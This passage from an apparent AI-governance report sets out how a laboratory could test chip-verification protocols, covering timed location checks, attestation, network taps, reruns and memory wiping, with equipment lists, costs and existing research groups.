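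For joint acceptance, the closest precedents are exercises in verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. Britain and Norway began working on this in 2007 and held a major exercise in Norway in 2009. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the state dismantling a warhead, and British staff played inspectors from a non-nuclear state. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. The inspectors could follow the item through dismantlement, and confirm the presence of cobalt with a jointly developed information barrier, without seeing anything the host wanted to hide. But the exercise did not establish how to prove that the item was a genuine warhead at the start, or how to trust equipment that had been in the host's hands.

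In 2017 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States held a larger exercise, called LETTERPRESS, at a British air base. A multinational team inspected a mock weapon under agreed procedures. The exercise showed that such a team could work at a military site, and that much depends on what the parties negotiate beforehand. Everyone involved in the two exercises wanted the procedures to succeed, so neither exercise tested them against an adversary.

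An exercise with AI chips could be more realistic, because accelerators are on general sale. The hosts could use genuine ones, and inspectors could take some apart afterwards to check their conclusions. Swapping roles would also be worth copying. Engineers who run a data centre would probably find inventive ways to cheat, and would learn what an inspector needs to see.

### How far chip protocols have got

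| Check | Best evidence so far | Next test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging for altered circuits | Blind trial on older chips, which found 37 of 40 planted changes | Blind trial with lookalike cells, on a current accelerator |
| Attestation on Nvidia GPUs | Commercial use; outsiders broke the link between report and machine for under $1,000 | Hostile trial of a version that addresses this |
| Timed location checks | Prototypes on H100s and a measurement of one B200 | Blind trial with chips moved abroad |
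| Software fingerprints | Honest trial on 24 H200s | Restarts and far more chips, then a blind trial |
| Self-checking program (SAGE) | Its designers detected their own altered version on an A100 | A design without the known gap |
| Memory wiping | Designers' own timing measurements | Blind trial with hidden data |
| Firmware licences and embedded off-switches | Written designs | Working prototypes |
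| Cankaya's network gateway | Written design and a software simulation | Demonstration device at full speed |

No published test shows a complete chip protocol withstanding a team that was trying to break it. The closest is the German laboratory's test of OpenTitan, which is only one component and is not inside an AI accelerator. Attestation went through the stages in the wrong order, because customers were already relying on it when the TEE.fail attack was published.

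Timed location checks are the most urgent to test because of the Chip Security Act. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary and note that owners could falsify the result by using faster network routes or taking control of a landmark server. The bill allows a year before its first requirement takes effect. That is enough time for a trial on honest chips, a blind trial with chips moved abroad, and a few months of work by a hostile team, but too little to learn how reliable the method remains over a chip's working life.

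## What a laboratory needs to run the tests

A trial of timed location checks could begin almost at once, because a laboratory can rent accelerators in several countries and time their responses over the internet. Other trials need equipment that takes months to buy, or documents and keys that only the chip's maker can supply. A new laboratory should therefore contact the maker first, and run the tests that don't need its help while waiting for an answer.

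### Samples

The most useful samples are many chips of one model from several production lots (batches that went through the factory together). Chips from one lot may share some of their manufacturing variation, so a fingerprint that separates chips from different lots could still fail to distinguish two from the same wafer. A threshold chosen on one lot might also cause false alarms in the next. Few laboratories could afford to buy the 300 or so chips needed to show an error rate below 1%, so most will have to rent or borrow them.

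Planted substitutes should be as similar to the declared chip as possible. An A100 hidden among H100s makes the test too easy. Two harder cases are an H100 declared as an H200, which has essentially the same processor, and an H100 with 114 compute units declared as one with 132. For tests of individual identity, the best substitute is the chip of the same model whose fingerprint most closely matches the declared chip's.

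The laboratory also needs reference chips of documented origin. It should buy them anonymously from ordinary sellers, photograph the packaging and boards, and record each chip's public identity key on arrival. Dissection destroys a chip, so the laboratory needs several references from each lot and should keep some that it never lends out or opens.

### Hosts

For attestation tests, the server's processor matters as much as the accelerator. Gu and colleagues used a server with two 84-core AMD processors and eight H100s. Confidential computing did not yet work with multiple GPUs on that machine, so they connected a single H100 to a virtual machine. The processor keeps this virtual machine's memory hidden from the rest of the server. They prepared two such virtual machines, with different versions of Linux and Nvidia's driver. A laboratory starting now would also want Blackwell chips, because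 Fleet Intelligence cannot attest an H100.

The laboratory should use fixed versions of the GPU firmware, driver, processor firmware and operating system, and keep a copy of every installer. Reference measurements apply to only one version, and an update can invalidate a fingerprint, so the laboratory should change one item at a time when testing updates. At least one host should have a processor that the TEE.fail attack defeated, because owners will keep using such processors for years and tests on only newer ones would miss the weakness.

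### What only the maker can supply

| Item | What it allows | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware files | Tests of old and new versions | Drivers and updates include them; only the maker has the source code |
| Reference measurements | Comparison with a chip's report | Nvidia publishes them for approved versions |
| Register documentation | Knowing which settings the owner can still change | Maker |
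| Test keys | Loading deliberately altered firmware | Maker |
| Debug-enabled chips | Watching what the security processor does | Maker |

Test keys are probably the most valuable item. A blind trial of attestation requires planting chips with altered firmware, but secure boot stops a normal chip from running it. Without test keys, the laboratory can plant only genuine firmware that is out of date, which an honest owner might also have by accident. The trial would then not show whether attestation detects altered firmware, which is the more serious kind of cheating.

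Nvidia's attestation result shows whether debugging is off, so debug-enabled chips would fail the normal check. They are therefore suitable for studying the protocol but not for measuring its error rates.

A laboratory can learn a good deal without the maker's help. Nvidia has published part of its driver's source code, and Gu and colleagues modified it to record the driver's messages to the chip. For the closed parts, they substituted modified software libraries and observed the effects from outside. A laboratory could also load the published design of Caliptra or OpenTitan onto an FPGA with its own keys. It could then alter the firmware freely, but the results would apply to that design and not to the root of trust in an H100.

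### Instruments

Memory challenges need the most precise clock, because an answer fetched from another server arrives only a microsecond or two late. Cankaya expects the network card to add tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds of timing variation if the software bypasses the operating system. A single answer, rather than an average of hundreds, might then be enough to show that the data came from another server. But he knows of no demonstration that a timing device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. The laboratory should put the device beside the server and measure its normal timing variation before testing any cheats.

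The hashing device in a network tap need not be expensive. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 12 hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits a second, four times what a typical data-centre link carries. These circuits would fill about 13% of an FPGA that costs roughly $4,000. The laboratory could also buy commercial taps, like the dozens that the German stock exchange uses to record its traffic.

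The owner has to keep the original data as well as the hashes. By the Oxford team's estimates, each GPU produces about 2,000 tokens a second, and each token takes up 200 bytes when the server sends it separately. A server with eight GPUs would therefore produce

8 × 2,000 × 200 = 3.2 million bytes a second,

or about 101 terabytes in a year of continuous use. Four 28-terabyte hard drives, at about €500 each in early 2026, would hold it.

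A tap captures only the traffic that passes the point where it is installed. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping every link between racks would still miss traffic inside each rack. To monitor the links between GPUs, a laboratory needs taps that handle much faster signals, and engineers have not yet established whether simple splitters work well enough at those speeds.

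For fingerprints and timed challenges, the laboratory needs to control the chip's temperature and fix its clock speed, because running a chip 1% faster could hide an altered program. It should also have its own power meter on each server, because the chip's power readings come from its firmware, which may itself be under test.

Tests by a hostile team should run on a network disconnected from the internet, so that attack tools can't escape. Only a test of Cankaya's gateway also needs a radio-shielded room and power-line filters. The best filters are expensive to buy in quantity because manufacturers assemble and test them mostly by hand. Cankaya suggests using ordinary electronic parts to build prototypes of the devices that jam stray signals.

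For nearly all laboratories, contracting with a university or commercial facility for electron microscopy makes more sense than buying a microscope, provided that the laboratory can watch its own samples throughout. Otherwise, anyone relying on the result would also have to trust the facility's staff not to swap a chip.

### Why repeated calculations can disagree

Several protocols check a declared calculation by repeating it and comparing the results, but two honest runs can disagree. A computer stores each value to a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

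A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads. If the program combines their results in whatever order the threads finish, the total can change from one run to the next on the same chip. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the order, but the order may still differ between chip models and software versions, and it may depend on how many requests the chip processes together (the batch size). Usually only the last digits of the total change. But when a language model assigns almost equal probabilities to two tokens, that small difference can change which one it outputs, and the rest of the text then changes too.

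Cankaya's solution is to avoid calculations whose order depends on which thread finishes first, and to record everything else that affects rounding:

- the chip model
- the model's exact weights, in the number format that the chip used
- how the owner divided the work among chips
- the version of every piece of software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes during normal use, and recording it takes a single number. With this record, a verifier can reproduce the arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware, by simulating the original order of additions, though Cankaya's simulator is not yet efficient. It may be easier to use software whose results do not depend on the batch size. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software, apparently with little loss of speed.

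To test the list, the laboratory could run the same prompt 1,000 times on one chip with all five items fixed, then change them one at a time. If two runs differ when all five match, the list is incomplete. Network traffic can vary too, because an operating system may divide the same data into different packets each time it sends it. A tap that hashes whole packets would record different hashes for identical answers when this happens.

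A standard set of jobs would make results from different laboratories comparable. The code from *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) is a reasonable start. It includes training runs for two language models and text, image and video generation, all with public models and data.

### Equipment and cost by protocol

The hardware costs below assume that an accelerator costs $30,000 to buy or $4 an hour to rent. Both prices vary a good deal with the model and the contract. The FPGA and hard-drive prices come from Cankaya and colleagues, and the price of the equipment for attacking a server's memory comes from the TEE.fail study. The table leaves out the cost of staff and, for purchased equipment, the rest of each server.

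| Protocol | Minimum set-up | Maker's help needed | Approximate hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fingerprints | 300 rented chips for an hour each | None | $1,200 |
| Timed location checks | 20 rented chips in several countries for a day | None for timing; firmware changes to tie the reply to a key | $1,900 |
| Connection limits outside the chip | Two linked servers with two rented GPUs each, for a week | None | $2,700 |
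| Attestation | Two servers with one accelerator each, so that one can relay for the other | Test keys, to plant altered firmware | $60,000, plus under $1,000 to attack the server's memory |
| Memory challenges | One server and a timing device based on an FPGA | A list of all the chip's memory, including any hidden from software | $34,000 |
| Network tap and reruns | One server to run a model, an FPGA, and one server to check it | None | $64,000, plus €500 per hard drive |
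| Firmware licences and off-switches | A working model on an FPGA, then real chips | None for the model; essential for real chips | $4,000 for the model |
| Imaging | Five chips to dissect and a contract with a microscope facility | Design file, or a reference chip | $150,000, plus the facility's fees |

Imaging has the least certain cost. If a facility charged $200 an hour, imaging a whole H100 die at the Bochum team's pace would cost more than $5 million, so the laboratory would have to choose a few small areas and get a quote for them.

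### A laboratory of rented GPUs

A laboratory can begin with a cloud account and two or three people who can program GPUs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports tests on five rented GPUs, run without special access. A full set of readings from the B200 took about 2.5 seconds, and the raw data for all the GPUs totaled 76 megabytes. The main constraint was time on the machines. The B200 rental was too short for the repeated runs needed to put a confidence interval on the division found between its two dies.

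Renting 300 times may yield fewer than 300 different chips. If a provider has 1,000 chips and assigns them at random, 300 rentals will cover only about 259 of them. The laboratory should record the identifier each chip reports so it can count repeats correctly. Getting the same chip again a week later is useful because the laboratory can check whether the fingerprint survived a restart and another customer's work.

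Rented chips can also be used for a blind trial of location checks, in which one person rents machines in several countries and gives false addresses for some of them, and the others try to identify the false addresses. The same study shows that the direction of measurement makes a large difference. For a machine in Sofia, the experimenters timed signals from the machine to 30 public reference points. This narrowed its location only to a circle with a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and the test accepted Reykjavik as a possible location. When they instead had more than 160 measurement devices around the world send signals to the machine, as they did to locate the B200, they placed a V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site. In the B200 test, one device reported an impossibly short time, probably because somebody had registered it at the wrong location, so a laboratory also has to check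 the recorded locations of the devices it uses.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested connection limits on two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s. Training a model across both servers produced about 1 gigabyte a second of traffic between them in one run and 2 to 3 gigabytes a second in others, while answering text queries produced about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to training, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 megabyte a second for this set-up. Loading a model onto the servers briefly exceeds the cap, so the rules would have to allow for that.

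They also tried to get around the cap with DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers exchange results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. This reduced the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, sending 10 terabytes would take 116 days, and sending 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the cap withstands basic attempts at evasion, including DiLoCo. That conclusion seems too strong if the owner is willing to wait a day, or to exchange results even less often.

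Their monitoring software took a reading every 15 seconds and averaged the readings over five minutes. This is enough to enforce a cap on total data, because the counters record every byte, but the averages cannot show the short bursts that might reveal what kind of work is running. The software also runs on the owner's servers, so a hostile trial would need a tap or another meter that the owner doesn't control.

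### One owned server with taps

A laboratory that owns its server can open the case, change the cooling, install old firmware and restart the machine whenever it likes, none of which a cloud provider is likely to allow. The GPUs in an eight-GPU server like the one Gu and colleagues used would cost $240,000 at the assumed price. A laboratory interested only in attestation could start with one or two GPUs.

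Any laboratory would do well to make its early mistakes on a cheap computer, as Amodo Design did with its memory-wiping work. According to samdorey, the team first tried its method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory as well as an attached disk. Standard versions of Linux block direct access to physical memory, so the team built its own minimal operating system, which the computer loaded over the network each time it started. Mistakes about which memory was safe to overwrite crashed the machine. The team then moved to a server with H200s and a 32-core AMD processor.

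The smallest useful tap set-up, according to Cankaya and colleagues, has one server running a model, an FPGA-based tap and a second server to check the results. They consider this representative of larger systems, which would need more of the same hardware. That is probably true for hashing, but such a small set-up would have too few faults to measure how often honest hardware fails. Meta's training of Llama 3 had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would have one about every 260 days.

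### A full rack with imaging access

Tests of bandwidth limits need more chips, because the right threshold depends on how many chips share a connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a GPU running a large model produces at most about 10,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second. A group of 72 could therefore send 1.4 megabytes a second while doing only permitted work, which is more than their proposed cap for two small servers. The A100s they used lacked the fast direct links that most training clusters have, and exchanged data within a server at about one-twentieth of the usual speed.

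A rack of 72 accelerators would cost about $2.2 million at the assumed price. At 1,200 watts each, the chips alone would draw 86 kilowatts, and running them continuously for a year would use about $76,000 of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Few university buildings can power and cool such a rack, so the laboratory may have to rent its own locked space in a data centre. At Meta's rate, the rack would have an unexpected interruption about once a month, which is still too rare for good statistics but frequent enough to practise investigating interruptions.

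This is also the size at which tamper tests make sense. One team could fit altered boards, replace seals or remove a speed cap on some of the servers, and another could inspect the whole rack and send a few suspect chips for imaging. The laboratory would need spare servers, because the tests would ruin some of them.

### People, permissions and weaknesses

Staff will cost more than equipment in all but the largest laboratories. Five engineers at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, four times as much as the accelerators in an eight-GPU server. Between them, they need to understand firmware, GPU programming, networks and statistics, and at least one should have run a data centre. The hostile team should be separate and not report to the people who designed the protocol.

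Before starting, the laboratory should get written permission from everyone whose equipment it tests. A cloud contract may forbid security testing, so the laboratory should attack only hardware it owns. Sending chips abroad for a location trial may require an export licence, so it is better to use machines already in other countries. If the maker supplies keys or documents, it will probably ask for a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory should insist on keeping the right to publish error rates and attack costs, or the maker could suppress an unwelcome result.

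Gu and colleagues reported all their security findings to Nvidia's product security team, which is normal practice when the maker can fix the problem. Disclosing a weakness in a verification protocol is harder, because a cheat could exploit it until every affected chip has the fix, and some flaws can't be fixed in existing hardware. The laboratory should agree beforehand who learns of a flaw first and how long they have before publication. Under a treaty, it would have to tell both sides at the same time. Until then, it should keep the details and any attack tools on computers with no network connection.

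### Who is already doing this work

Amodo Design appears to have the broadest practical programme. Besides its memory tests, it has compared kinds of network tap and is investigating whether optical splitters work on the fastest links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo also built a prototype this year that uses programmable network processors to limit each server tray's bandwidth. Cankaya points to a note Amodo published in June on algorithms for verifying training and the everyday running of models.

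Amodo has also given the whole tap-and-rerun approach poor grades for progress. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the basic algorithms have advanced a good deal, but the security of the checking servers, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits are all "not on track". Hostile testing of the reruns has not started. Lucid Computing plans a European test site, close to what a regime needs, to find out which combinations of evidence survive attack, and at what cost.

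A laboratory could reuse software from *Fides*, an open-source test bed for a tap that hashes network packets. *Fides* follows the verification agenda in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. The company Ulyssean built an earlier physical tap in 2025.

Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab, part of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, aims to turn governance ideas into hardware designs and then early prototypes. It expected to release its first design profile in late 2026. Its website lists 16 people but no equipment, so its main resource for now seems to be expertise. Its members include Petrie and Cankaya, who disagree about whether rival states could ever trust a shared processor. The lab would be a natural place to design the experiment to test that question.

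ARIA, the British agency that commissioned flexHEG's technical design, funds related work, but little of that money is clearly for testing chips. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists an active project on hardware-level AI safety verification at the universities of Manchester and Birmingham, among grants of up to an initial £500,000. These grants support mathematical approaches, so the project may be closer to proving designs correct than to measuring finished chips.

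ARIA's larger *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely and verify one another. One of its short preliminary projects, at Cambridge, reviewed ways to make supply-chain data cryptographically verifiable. These methods could help document where reference chips came from. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered £100,000 to £3 million per team for 3 to 18 months, and its research track included new ways of establishing trust in physical systems. The largest grant would pay for a rack of accelerators and leave some money for staff. The call closed in March, so a new laboratory would have to wait for another round or find another sponsor.
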